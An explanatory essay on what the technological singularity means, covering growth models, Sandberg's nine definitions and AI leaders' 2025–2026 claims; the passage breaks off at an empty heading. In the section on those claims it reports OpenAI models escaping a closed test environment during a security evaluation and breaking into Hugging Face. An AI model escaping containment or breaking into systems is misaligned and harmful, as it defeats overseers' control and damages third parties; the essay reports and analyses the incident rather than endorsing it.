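# Definitions and Models of the Technological Singularity

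## What is a singularity in mathematics, and how did the word come to be used of technology?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which technology changes so fast, or is directed by minds so much more capable than ours, that human life could not continue in its present form. Writers use the term for several different claims, including that technical progress keeps speeding up, that machines will design better machines without human help, and that nobody can foresee events beyond a certain point. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2010) lists nine meanings.

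In mathematics, where the word comes from, a singularity is a point at which a function is no longer well-behaved, usually because its value or slope goes to infinity. Most writers on the technological singularity, including those who started the discussion, do not mean a literal infinity. Much of the confusion about the term comes from readers who assume that they all do.

### The first statements

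John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician and computing pioneer, died in February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam, also a mathematician, wrote a memoir of him for the American Mathematical Society, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). In it he recalled a conversation between them about how technology kept advancing faster. This seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could no longer live as they had until then. Ulam described the conversation in a single sentence and did not say when it took place or which of them chose the term. In a letter of December 1957, now in the archives of the Institute for Advanced Study, he told Robert Oppenheimer that he had written the draft "in haste" to meet a deadline.

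"Essential singularity" has a technical sense that both men would have known. In the theory of complex functions, a function takes values as close as one likes to every complex number in any region around an essential singularity, however small, rather than simply growing toward infinity. If they meant the term technically, it suggests unpredictability more than boundless growth, but it may equally have been a figure of speech.

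The British statistician I. J. Good reached a similar idea by thinking about machines, though he did not use the word "singularity". Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined teaching a machine of human ability how it was constructed, then asking it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected an "explosive development in science" to follow, and his guess at the date was 1978. In a note he explained that "explosive" meant far faster than anything science had seen before, which is still a finite rate. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the version that almost everyone quotes. It defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and the result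 would be an "intelligence explosion". He wrote of the later machines, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to technology. The entry *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction traces the term in print to his short piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine. It also reproduces a 2001 interview in which Vinge dated his first use of "technological singularity" to a scientific panel in 1982. In *Omni* he wrote that once we create intelligences greater than our own, history will have reached "a kind of singularity", which he compared to the centre of a black hole, where nobody can see in.

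Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded". He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He read von Neumann as still thinking of ordinary progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

Neither Ulam, Good nor Vinge wrote that any quantity would become infinite. Vinge described the process as an "exponential runaway", and an exponential curve has a finite value at every date. Infinities entered the subject through the equations people wrote to describe accelerating growth, which take a little calculus to understand.

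### Levels, growth rates and doubling times

A level is how much of something there is, such as the number of people or the dollar value of output. Its growth rate is its proportional increase per unit of time, such as 2% a year. A level can rise forever while its growth rate falls. For example, something that gains 10 units a year grows at 10% a year when its level is 100 and at 1% when its level is 1,000.

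The doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. For continuous growth at a rate g, it equals the natural logarithm of 2 divided by g, or about 0.693/g. At a constant 2% a year, the doubling time is about 34.7 years.

Models of runaway growth mostly take one simple form. Write A for the level and dA/dt for the speed at which it rises, and suppose that the speed depends only on the level already reached:

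dA/dt = f(A)

The function f describes feedback, or how much the present stock of people, knowledge or machine ability contributes to its own growth. Five choices of f cover most of those used in the literature. In the table, A₀ is the starting level, k and K are positive constants, and "log" means the natural logarithm.

| Type of growth | f(A) | A at time t | Growth rate | Does A reach infinity? |
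|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | k | A₀ + kt | Falls towards zero | Never |
| Exponential | kA | A₀ e^(kt) | Constant at k | Never |
| Doubly exponential | kA log A, with A₀ above 1 | A₀^(e^(kt)) | Rises without bound | Never |
| Hyperbolic | kA^2 | A₀/(1 - kA₀t) | Rises without bound | Yes, at t = 1/(kA₀) |
| Logistic | kA(1 - A/K), with A₀ below K | K/(1 + (K/A₀ - 1)e^(-kt)) | Falls from near k to zero if A₀ is small | No, it levels off at K |

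The logistic curve looks exponential while A is small compared with the ceiling K, because the term in brackets is close to 1. As A nears K, that term approaches 0 and growth slows to a stop. Sandberg suggests that knowledge might follow this curve if the universe holds only a limited stock of useful facts, since each one becomes harder to find as fewer remain.

A numerical example shows the difference between exponential and hyperbolic growth. Two quantities both start at 1 and initially grow by 2% a year. The first grows exponentially, so it keeps that rate, doubling after 35 years and reaching about 2.7 by year 50.

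The second follows dA/dt = 0.02A^2. Its growth rate is 0.02A, so the rate doubles whenever A does. The solution is A = 50/(50 - t), which reaches 2 in year 25, 4 in year 37.5 and 8 in year 43.75. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + ... = 50 years. The quantity is 50 at t = 49 and passes 500 a little over five weeks before t = 50, when the formula divides by zero.

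*Financial bubbles* (2014), which applies the same arithmetic to runaway prices, gives a version with steps. The growth rate stays at 2% until the population has doubled, then jumps to 4% until it has doubled again, and so on. The first doubling takes 34.65 years, the second half as long, the third a quarter as long, and the whole series adds up to 69.3 years. This is later than the smooth curve's 50 years only because the rate rises after each doubling instead of continuously. Both curves blow up because their doubling times shrink fast enough to have a finite sum.

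### How to find the date of blow-up

There is no need to solve the equation to learn whether a model contains a finite-time singularity. While the level is A it rises at speed f(A), so a small further rise dA takes a time dA/f(A). Adding up those times from the starting level to infinity gives the date t* at which A becomes infinite:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

If the integral is finite, A reaches infinity on that date; otherwise it never does. The function f must also stay above zero as A rises, because growth stops at any level where f falls to zero. The logistic curve fails this condition because its f is zero at K.

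In the worked example, f(A) = 0.02A^2 and A₀ = 1. The integral of 50/A^2 from 1 to infinity is 50, as expected.

The same calculation covers every power of A. With f(A) = kA^r and r above 1,

t* = 1/(k(r - 1)A₀^(r-1))

which is finite however small the excess of r over 1. Keep k at 0.02 and A₀ at 1, and the formula reduces to 50/(r - 1) years. An exponent of 2 gives 50 years, 1.5 gives 100, 1.1 gives 500 and 1.01 gives 5,000. At r = 1 or below, the integral diverges and there is no date. Within the family of power laws, then, growth whose rate keeps rising always ends in a singularity. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, rely on this when they note that the growth rate need only increase with an arbitrarily small positive power of the population for a blow-up to follow.

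Super-exponential growth does not always reach infinity in finite time, as the philosopher Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). His example is f(A) = A log A. The growth rate, f(A)/A, is then log A, which has no upper limit, so A eventually outgrows every exponential. But the integral of 1/(A log A), which gives the time taken to reach A, is log(log A). That expression goes to infinity as A does, so A would take infinitely long to reach infinity.

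If dA/dt = 0.02A log A and A starts at 2.718, the initial growth rate is again 2%. The first doubling takes about 26 years, the second 17 and the third 13. The doublings keep getting shorter, but the nth takes roughly 50/n years when n is large, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... has no limit, so A never becomes infinite in a finite time. A grows less than sixfold in the first 50 years and about 600-fold in the first 100. After 200 years, it has grown by a factor with 24 digits.

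A small change in the growth equation can decide whether there is a singularity. Ord points out that A log A log(log A) also avoids one, while A(log A)^2 does not. A forecaster therefore cannot infer a singularity from rising growth rates alone. In one of Ord's examples, an ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, the level follows e^(0.05t^2), with t in months. This growth is super-exponential, but the level remains finite at every date.

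### The knife-edge

Exact exponential growth is a more restrictive assumption than it looks, and economists describe it as a knife-edge case. In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, the growth rate stays constant only if r is exactly 1. If r is 0.99, the growth rate drifts down towards zero, and if r is 1.01, A becomes infinite in a finite time.

In *Perspectives on Growth Theory* (1994), the economist Robert Solow used this point to criticize a group of growth models from the 1980s. These models assumed constant returns to capital, including skills and knowledge, so 20% more capital gave 20% more output. Robert Lucas, who had built one of the models, had already remarked that slightly diminishing returns would stop permanent growth. Solow worked out what slightly increasing returns would do.

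Solow let output be K^(1+h), where K is capital, and let a country invest a share s of its output. The blow-up integral then shows that output becomes infinite in about 1/(sh) years, if the capital stock is worth roughly one year's output. Solow set s at 0.1 and h at 0.05, so that 20% more capital yields a little over 21% more output. He thought statisticians might be unable to detect so small a departure from constant returns, yet it would give a country like Germany or France infinite output in about 200 years.

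The objection that the date might be too remote to matter also fails, because putting it a million years off would require an h of 0.00001, which could not be distinguished from zero by measurement. Solow concluded that a theory that works only if returns are exactly constant is no basis for explaining growth, and that one would have to believe in the tooth fairy to expect such luck.

This argument assumes that f is a power of A with an unknown exponent, and Ord questions how far that assumption can be relied on. Someone who is unsure about the form of f, and not just about the exponent, should give some probability to functions like A log A. He suggests that such a function could arise if A counts AI systems doing research and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of their number, because each learns a little from the others. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had defended the same form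 more than twenty years earlier, partly because it avoids an infinity. Ord still regards the zone as narrow, since even a mild tendency for ideas to get harder to find would push growth out of it. Even if such functions are allowed, Solow's warning still applies, and anyone proposing a model that yields steady exponential growth should explain why returns would sit on the edge.

### What an infinity in a model means

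Hardly anyone who builds these models expects a real quantity to become infinite. Ord doubts that anyone working in the field believes it, and Sandberg, who includes infinite progress among his nine meanings of the term, says few if any people find it plausible. A finite planet cannot support an infinite population. Information also has a physical limit, though a very high one. Sandberg puts the maximum for a system of one kilogram and one metre at about 10^43 bits.

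Modellers expect the equation to stop applying some time before t*. Physicists treat Newton's theory of gravity the same way. In that theory, the pull between two point masses grows without limit as the distance between them approaches zero, but real bodies have a size and collide first. Physicists therefore don't infer that infinite forces exist, and they still use the theory to calculate orbits. Johansen and Sornette, who work in geophysics and condensed matter physics, apply the same reasoning to population and economics. They describe singularities as "mathematical idealisations" that signal a change of regime, and give as examples black holes, fluid flow and a spinning coin that rattles faster and faster until it suddenly lies flat.

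A small change to the worked example shows that a model can predict well for a long time even if it must eventually fail. Add a ceiling of 1,000, so that dA/dt = 0.02A^2(1 - A/1000), and again start at 1. The pure hyperbola reaches 5 in year 40.0 and 100 in year 49.5. The curve with the ceiling reaches 5 in year 40.1 and 100 in year 49.7, then passes 500 in year 50.2 and flattens out just under 1,000 within a few months. An observer in year 40 could not tell the two curves apart, and would have good reason to plan for a dramatic change around year 50. But the observer could not tell how high the ceiling was, because the early data would look the same with a ceiling of 10,000. A much lower ceiling would make even the predicted date wrong, since with a ceiling of 10 the level would not reach 5 until year 51.

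Some infinities could occur without anything impossible happening. Physicists distinguish an essential singularity (in a different sense from the one in complex analysis) from a coordinate singularity, which comes from the choice of measure and vanishes under another. The early equations for a black hole contained an infinity at its outer boundary, and physicists took decades to establish that it was a coordinate singularity. Ord gives a parallel from engineering. If a machine's reliability rises to 100%, the average time between its failures becomes infinite simply because it no longer makes mistakes. An infinity in a growth model may be similarly harmless, depending on what A measures.

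Some economists are stricter and reject any model that predicts an infinity. Sandberg quotes a 2007 paper on the growth of knowledge that turns this into a formal test with two conditions. Knowledge must not become infinite in finite time, and it must fall to zero only in the infinitely distant past. For dA/dt = kA^r, only r = 1 meets both conditions. If r is above 1, knowledge becomes infinite in finite time, and if r is below 1, the curve traced backwards reaches zero at a definite date.

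That result ought to trouble those who propose the test, because the only model that passes is the one Solow said nobody should believe in without extraordinary luck. The mistake seems to be requiring a simple equation to hold for all time. Sandberg replies similarly that there is no reason to demand this of a highly abstract model, and he would judge it mainly by how well it fits past and present growth, well away from the singularity.

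Solow's objection is better than the formal test, but it applies to fewer models. He attacked theories of permanent growth, which were supposed to explain the very long run. A model of the next thirty years doesn't have to do that. It should be judged on whether it predicts data it was not fitted to better than an equally simple exponential or logistic curve does, and whether separate measurements of the returns put the exponent clearly above 1. It should also come with an account of what will eventually halt the growth and a rough estimate of when.

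Even good answers would leave the singularity unproven. The blow-up integral runs to infinity, and Ord stresses that returns over any finite range can neither establish nor exclude a finite value for it, because faster growth in one stretch can make up for slow growth in another. Measurements can support a hyperbola over the range they cover. A forecaster who excuses the infinity by saying that the equation will fail before t* can no longer use that equation to describe the world at t*.

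## What do different writers mean by a technological singularity?

Several claims about a technological singularity do not require growth to speed up. Sandberg lists nine meanings of the term and names one or two proponents for nearly all of them. Many writers, including Vinge in his 1993 essay, use several meanings at once, and Sandberg complains that they conflate events that will probably happen together but need not.

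### Sandberg's nine meanings

The broadest definition is *accelerating change*, in which technology grows exponentially or faster and the economy and society change with it. Sandberg names Kurzweil and the futurist John Smart as proponents. *Self-improving technology*, which he attributes to the computer scientist Gary Flake, means that better technology lets people develop the next technology sooner. An *intelligence explosion* applies the same idea to minds, with smarter systems producing still smarter ones in a strong feedback loop. Sandberg lists Good and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, under this definition. The *emergence of superintelligence* is the arrival of something smarter than humans, however it comes about. The Singularity Institute, a research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, defined the singularity this way.

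Vinge proposes the *prediction horizon*, the idea that rapid change or superhuman minds will make the future impossible to foresee with our present knowledge. Another meaning is a *phase transition*, a shift to a new form of organisation. Sandberg traces it to the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin and to two students of self-organising systems, Valentin Turchin and Francis Heylighen. Turchin wrote of "metasystem transitions", in which separate systems come under common control and become parts of a larger one. When single cells formed multicellular bodies, for example, they specialised, and most lost the ability to live alone. Heylighen expects humans and their technology to merge into a global superorganism in a similar way. Sandberg finds the model mostly qualitative, because it yields no predictions without a detailed account of the parts.

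For Sornette and the physicist Geoffrey West, the singularity is a *complexity disaster*. As a system becomes larger and more connected, it produces greater benefits but becomes less stable, and eventually a crisis forces it to behave differently. Sandberg (2011), in *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, describes such a model for cities. A city spends resources on maintaining what it has and on growing. Economies of scale drive its growth towards a blow-up, but shortages stop it first. Innovation can relieve the shortages, but each new crisis then arrives sooner than the last.

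The *inflexion point* is the date at which change stops speeding up and starts to slow, as on a logistic curve. The forecaster Theodore Modis used "singularity" this way, as did the Extropians, a 1990s group who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. *Infinite progress* is the literal reading, which hardly anyone holds. Sandberg allows one possible exception, the physicist Frank Tipler, who imagined a collapsing universe whose contents reach an infinite information state at the final moment. Even in that theory, the inhabitants would never experience that state, because it lies an infinite subjective time away.

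The table lists what each meaning requires. In the table, "acceleration" means that technology advances more each year than it did the year before, which can happen even while the growth rate falls. The tests in the last column follow from the definitions, but Sandberg does not propose them.

| Meaning | What would happen | Needs AI? | Needs acceleration? | What would count for or against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
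| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and society changes with it | No | Yes | For: doubling times hold steady or shrink in many fields. Against: they lengthen |
| Self-improving technology | Better tools speed up the making of further tools | No | Yes | For: new tools cut the time to the next advance. Against: advances come no faster as tools improve |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems make still smarter ones in a strong loop | Usually, though enhanced human brains might do | Yes | For: AI takes over research on AI and progress speeds up. Against: it takes over and progress does not |
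| Emergence of superintelligence | Something smarter than humans comes to exist | Usually, with the same exception | No | For: a system beats the best people at nearly all intellectual work. Against: wide gaps persist |
| Prediction horizon | Nobody can foresee events beyond some point | No | No | For: good forecasters start to fail at ever shorter range. Against: their record holds up through the change |
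| Phase transition | A new form of organisation takes over | No | No | For: people or institutions become dependent parts of a larger system. Against: the old ones stay in charge |
| Complexity disaster | Growing complexity ends in a crisis | No | Yes | For: crises bunch together as systems grow. Against: bigger systems are no less stable |
| Inflexion point | Change passes its fastest point and slows | No | Yes, beforehand | For: yearly gains peak and then decline for a long time. Against: they keep rising |
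| Infinite progress | Some rate of progress becomes infinite on a date | No | Yes | For: new data keep to a hyperbola, though data can never show the infinity. Against: they fall below it |

Sandberg counts plain exponential growth as accelerating change, so an economy that grew by 2% a year forever would qualify, though few people would call that a singularity. Anyone who uses the word in this sense probably means a rising growth rate, or at least a much higher one, and should say which.

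### Shorter lists

Sandberg thinks that three groups cover most of the literature: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. He credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with noticing this in 1998. Commenting on Vinge, Bostrom separated three claims that Vinge seemed to hold together: that progress becomes almost vertical, that superintelligence arrives, and that nobody can predict what follows. He asked whether, if only the first two came true, we should say that there was no singularity or that there was one and Vinge had misdescribed it. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people do not misunderstand each other.

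Bostrom also wished that writers had kept unpredictability out of the definition. To say that the singularity is unpredictable is a very strong claim, since it means that nothing can be known about the later world, and anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the outcome good. He thought some things could be foreseen. For instance, a superintelligence would probably spread into space at a large fraction of the speed of light, and its makers' values would shape what it did there, unless they made a serious mistake in building it.

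Yudkowsky (2007) arrived at much the same groups, which he called schools, and split each into a modest claim and a bold one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, so we can date future inventions fairly precisely |
| Event horizon | Minds better than ours will make a future stranger than most science fiction | Predicting such a mind takes one at least as smart, so the future is absolutely unpredictable |
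| Intelligence explosion | Minds that improve minds create a positive feedback loop | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size |

He observed that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims conflict. For example, someone might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099. This contradicts the strong event-horizon claim, which rules out such predictions. It also contradicts the strong intelligence-explosion claim, because progress would no longer follow the old curve once new minds were running at the speed of transistors.

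In the last row, the threshold is one because a chain of improvements dies out below it. If each improvement triggers 0.9 others on average, a single improvement leads to a chain of about ten in total. If each triggers more than one, the expected chain keeps growing until something stops it. Two people can therefore agree that there is a feedback loop and still disagree about whether there will be an explosion.

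Yudkowsky dismissed the inflexion-point view of the singularity. He argued that a school of thought needs premises and consequences, and that "the moment when change is fastest" has none beyond its definition. This seems a little harsh, because growth on the logistic curve of the previous section is fastest at exactly half the ceiling. Anyone who could establish that technology followed such a curve and had passed its inflexion would therefore know roughly how much growth was left.

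In a 2010 paper, the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished looser and stricter senses of "singularity". In the loose sense, it means ever faster technological change with unpredictable results. In the strict sense, it means a point at which speed or intelligence becomes infinite. Chalmers chose a sense in between, an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, and left open whether machines would also get faster and whether either speed or intelligence would become infinite. His definition avoids treating an increase in speed alone as an increase in intelligence.

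In *Singularity Hypotheses*, the introduction to a volume of essays, Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) describe the singularity as an event or phase that will radically change civilization, and perhaps human nature, before the middle of this century. The causes they mention include genetic engineering and nanotechnology as well as AI. This definition is closest to Sandberg's phase transition, and it suits editors who want contributors from several camps. But it specifies no mechanism, and it includes a predicted date, so an identical upheaval in 2070 would not count.

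### Where the meanings come apart

Some of these definitions imply others. An intelligence explosion is a case of self-improving technology, and infinite progress in a field requires acceleration in that field. An intelligence explosion would also produce superintelligence if it went on long enough, but it could stop before reaching that level.

Self-improving technology does not guarantee accelerating change as Sandberg defines it. Let A be the level of technology, and suppose that dA/dt = 0.02A^0.5, starting from A = 1. Better technology speeds up further development, because the right-hand side rises with A. But the solution, A = (1 + 0.01t)^2, reaches only 4 after a hundred years, by which time the growth rate has dropped from 2% to 1%. The feedback is too weak to sustain even exponential growth.

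Superintelligence could come without any acceleration. Sandberg calls this a "linear takeover" and builds on a sketch by Yudkowsky. Suppose that human ability lies between 90 and 110 on some scale, and that machines start at 0 and gain two points a year. They reach the human range after 45 years and pass it ten years later. Sandberg quotes Vinge's answer to whether computers will ever be as smart as humans: "Yes, but only briefly". Progress is steady throughout, but an onlooker might still perceive a sudden jump in year 45, because people notice differences between human minds much more than differences between feeble machines.

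Intelligence has no natural unit, so the history in this example could look linear on one test and exponential on another that stretches the upper end. The choice of test affects whether intelligence appears to be exploding, but not whether machines have overtaken people, provided that both tests rank everyone in the same order. A claim about an intelligence explosion therefore needs a measure with meaningful units, such as the amount of research a system completes in a year. Two critics at the University of Sydney, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, deny that there is even a shared order. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes them as saying that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing", because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. If they are right, there is no definite date at which machines become "smarter than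 humans", although a machine that outperformed people at every task would presumably meet anyone's definition.

Acceleration can also be predictable. The hyperbola 50/(50 - t) speeds up without limit as t approaches 50, but anyone can calculate its value at t = 49. Kurzweil's forecasts treat technology as predictable in much the same way. He expected human-level AI around 2029 and a merging of humans and computers around 2045, and he would have had little reason to give such dates if he believed in a strict prediction horizon. Unpredictability also doesn't require acceleration, since a single strange new mind might be enough to cause it.

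### Local or global, fast or slow, event or process

Sandberg adds distinctions that apply across the list. A singularity might be local, with one machine or small group pulling ahead, or global, with the whole economy changing together. It might happen at the speed of computers, at the pace of hardware development, within a human life or over historical time. Writers also disagree about whether the important thing is a point in time, the process around it or the long trend behind it.

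The definition of an intelligence explosion does not require it to be fast, though people often assume it must be. Its speed depends as much on the generation time, which is how long one trip around the self-improvement loop takes, as on the strength of the feedback. If the first AI needed 40 years to produce its successor and each later generation took half as long as the one before, the whole series would take 80 years.

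Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* subdivides this meaning by which improvements have to feed back into further AI progress. In a software explosion, better AI programs alone would be enough to make progress accelerate. An AI-technology explosion would also need AI to improve chip design, and a full-stack explosion would need it to improve chip production as well. The software loop has the shortest delay, the time to train a new model, while the production loop has to wait for new factories. So a software explosion could perhaps happen quickly inside one company, whereas a full-stack explosion would involve much of the world's chip industry and look more like an economic boom.

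### The declarations of 2025 and 2026

Between June 2025 and October 2026, several leaders of AI companies announced that a singularity had begun or was close. In his blog essay *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started. His vocabulary comes from the idea of the singularity as a prediction horizon, but he did not use it that way, since he went on to predict the 2030s in some detail. He wrote that superintelligence was close, not that it already existed.

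Altman described accelerating change, aided by self-improving technology. AI tools were making researchers, including AI researchers, more productive, and he called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help make better AI systems, with humans doing anywhere from nearly all of the work to none of it. Altman said explicitly that no system was rewriting its own code entirely on its own.

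He also wrote that progress is one smooth curve that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". Every exponential curve looks this way from every point. If something doubles each decade, then at any date it will be 32 times larger in 50 years, and 50 years earlier it was about 3% of its current size. The image is a good argument for calm, but no reason to think that 2025 was special.

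On 25 July 2026 the podcast *Relentless* carried a shorter statement from Altman: "We are now, like, in the singularity." The published reports contain no definition from him, and journalists supplied different ones. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, defined the singularity as AI that surpasses humans. Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, set the threshold at technology that can improve itself. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* described it as the point beyond which humans cannot predict the technology's advance. The Week defined it as the moment when people can no longer keep up with AI's self-improvement.

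Altman probably didn't mean a prediction horizon, because in the same interview he forecast that the singularity would be "hugely positive". If he meant the emergence of superintelligence, he was claiming more than he had in 2025. The most natural reading is that he meant the gradual process described in his essay and thought it had gone further. Vice's *What Is 'The Singularity' and Should You Be Afraid?* reports that on another podcast, *The a16z Show*, he said the world was on the "eve of the singularity". "Eve" implies a starting date, so he seems to have used "singularity" for an event as well as a process.

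Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later became its rival, posted "We are in the Singularity" on the social network X on 22 July. He was replying to someone else's post about recent advances, which included an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's models had escaped from a closed test environment during a security evaluation and broken into the platform. Musk's statement fits any of the AI-related meanings, so there is little point in assigning it to one.

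Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious. According to Shivam's *AI singularity explained* (2026), Hassabis placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity" on 20 May, after Google's developer conference, and treated the current progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal. His wording suggests a process that had begun but whose main part lay ahead. This fits the view that an intelligence explosion or superintelligence was approaching but that neither had arrived.

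Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was the only one to define the singularity when announcing that it had begun. He spoke to finance officials and economists at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok on 17 October 2026. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026), the published text of his speech, defines the singularity as a future in which AI drastically raises the pace of science and technology, so that humans struggle to keep up. He believed that 2026 had brought convincing evidence that it had begun. In Asianet Newsable's summary, he described a feedback loop in which AI helps researchers make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, and these improvements allow more capable AI.

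Clark defines the singularity as accelerating change caused by AI, with an element of self-improving technology. He quoted Vinge's line about discarding our models, but he can't have meant it strictly, because he also cited an economic scenario for 2030 from Anthropic's own economists. His definition omits Vinge's condition that greater-than-human intelligence drives the progress. Clark also didn't claim that AI had taken over its own development. When he spoke at Oxford in May, he expected recursive self-improvement by 2028, according to an attendee's *Notes from Jack Clark's Lecture at Oxford*. The wire story about Bangkok, carried by Report as *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), describes him as warning of a singularity "where AI development outpaces human control". This changes the meaning again, since AI development can be hard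 to keep up with without being out of control.

Clark's definition concerns the pace of science as a whole. As evidence, he pointed to AI's solutions of long-standing mathematical problems, such as the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, to viruses that researchers had designed with AI, and to robots that run laboratory equipment. He also said that Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. These examples show how far AI's abilities have come, and they are good evidence that the pace of science is about to rise. They are weaker evidence that it has already risen, because none of them measures total scientific output over time.

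Shorter gaps between model releases do not prove that capabilities are growing faster, because, as Shivam notes, version numbers are partly a marketing decision. Shivam reports that Anthropic took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, then 186 days to get to its next leading model and 73 to the one after. Each gap was about 0.4 times as long as the one before. Had that pattern continued, the company would have released infinitely many models within about another 50 days. Instead, the gap settled at roughly 60 days in 2026.

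### What the critics were denying

Shivam collects the reactions to Altman's remark that several researchers gave Business Insider in late July 2026. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that the threshold had not been met and that he doubted Altman believed it had. Altman had recently suggested that AI might do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Russell's objection works if the singularity is an intelligence explosion that runs on automated research. It is weaker if the singularity is the gradual process in Altman's essay, which could begin well before AI did a large share of the research.

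Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, replied that "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." He thus rejects accelerating change as a definition, and his objection would also apply to Clark's lecture three months later. The objection is about what the word means, so no discovery in mathematics or biology could answer it.

Bostrom was less sure that anyone could tell. He compared the present to falling into a black hole, where a traveller crosses the event horizon without noticing, although return has become impossible. He saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems lack continual learning. The Week quotes him as saying that using one is like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) answers no for similar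 reasons, saying that AI could not yet learn as it went along or make itself smarter. The black hole comparison suits a point of no return, but it would be a poor guide to accelerating change, which should show up in data that anyone can inspect.

Other critics applied a test that is not among Sandberg's nine meanings. Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would involve AI escaping control, setting its own goals and sustaining itself. The models at Hugging Face were still pursuing a task that humans had assigned, and OpenAI could shut them down. The economist Ajay Agrawal likewise stressed that AI systems "do not want anything". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that people could still switch the systems off. James Barrat, who has written about the dangers of AI for years, however, agreed with Altman and took the break-in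 as proof that AI had "slipped from our control".

Loss of control is important, but it is a separate subject from an intelligence explosion. An AI that had no wants of its own and obeyed every instruction could still set off an intelligence explosion if it were told to design a better AI. A badly contained program can also do a lot of damage without being any smarter than its predecessor. The Hugging Face break-in is therefore evidence about security and how models pursue their goals, but it is hardly evidence about whether progress is accelerating.

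Some apparent disagreements disappear once the terms are defined. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March 2026 that artificial general intelligence had effectively arrived, and later dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". These statements are compatible because artificial general intelligence usually means AI that matches humans in all areas, which is not enough for a singularity in any of the nine senses.

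### Should writers drop the word?

Sandberg reports that some critics want to avoid the term altogether. Their case grew stronger in the summer of 2026, when Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined what they meant. A claim that fits half a dozen definitions is very hard to refute, because its author can retreat to a milder definition whenever evidence goes against a bolder one. Sandberg also found that the word leads some sceptics to dismiss the whole subject as an unphysical infinity, which leaves eight of the nine meanings unexamined.

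One reason to keep the word "singularity" is the common theme Sandberg sees in the earliest statements: technology changes quickly enough to call the present human condition into question. Another is Yudkowsky's observation that the core claims support each other. Evidence that AI can improve AI should make faster progress in general, and stranger futures, seem more likely, so it is reasonable to study these claims together under one name. Replacing the label might not help much anyway, since people already use "superintelligence" and "recursive self-improvement" just as loosely.

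The word "singularity" seems useful as the name of a subject, but too imprecise for a forecast unless the kind of singularity is specified. Doctors similarly use "cancer" for many diseases because the diseases have enough in common to be worth studying together, but patients still need to know which kind they have.

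## What do the arguments made in words establish?

I. J. Good, Vinge and several later writers argued for a singularity in prose, with few or no equations. If its premises hold, such an argument can show that one development would lead to another.

### Good's argument

Good's two premises are that an ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity and that designing machines is an intellectual activity. They imply only that the machine would be better than people at designing machines. Good wanted the stronger conclusion that each machine would design one better than itself, but he did not explain how to reach it.

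Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplies the missing step. If people build the ultraintelligent machine, it is one of the machines people can design. So if it can design something better than the best of those machines, it can design something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, which is a better designer than the machine that made it. The argument uses "better designer" to mean one that can reach a higher level, not just one that works faster or more cheaply.

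The result is a sequence of machines, each more capable than the last, but their capability can keep rising without ever exceeding a fixed limit. If the first successor is 10% more capable than its maker, the second 5%, the third 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. An explosion requires gains that shrink more slowly than this, if they shrink at all, and Good's premises do not guarantee such gains.

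### From AI to AI+ to AI++

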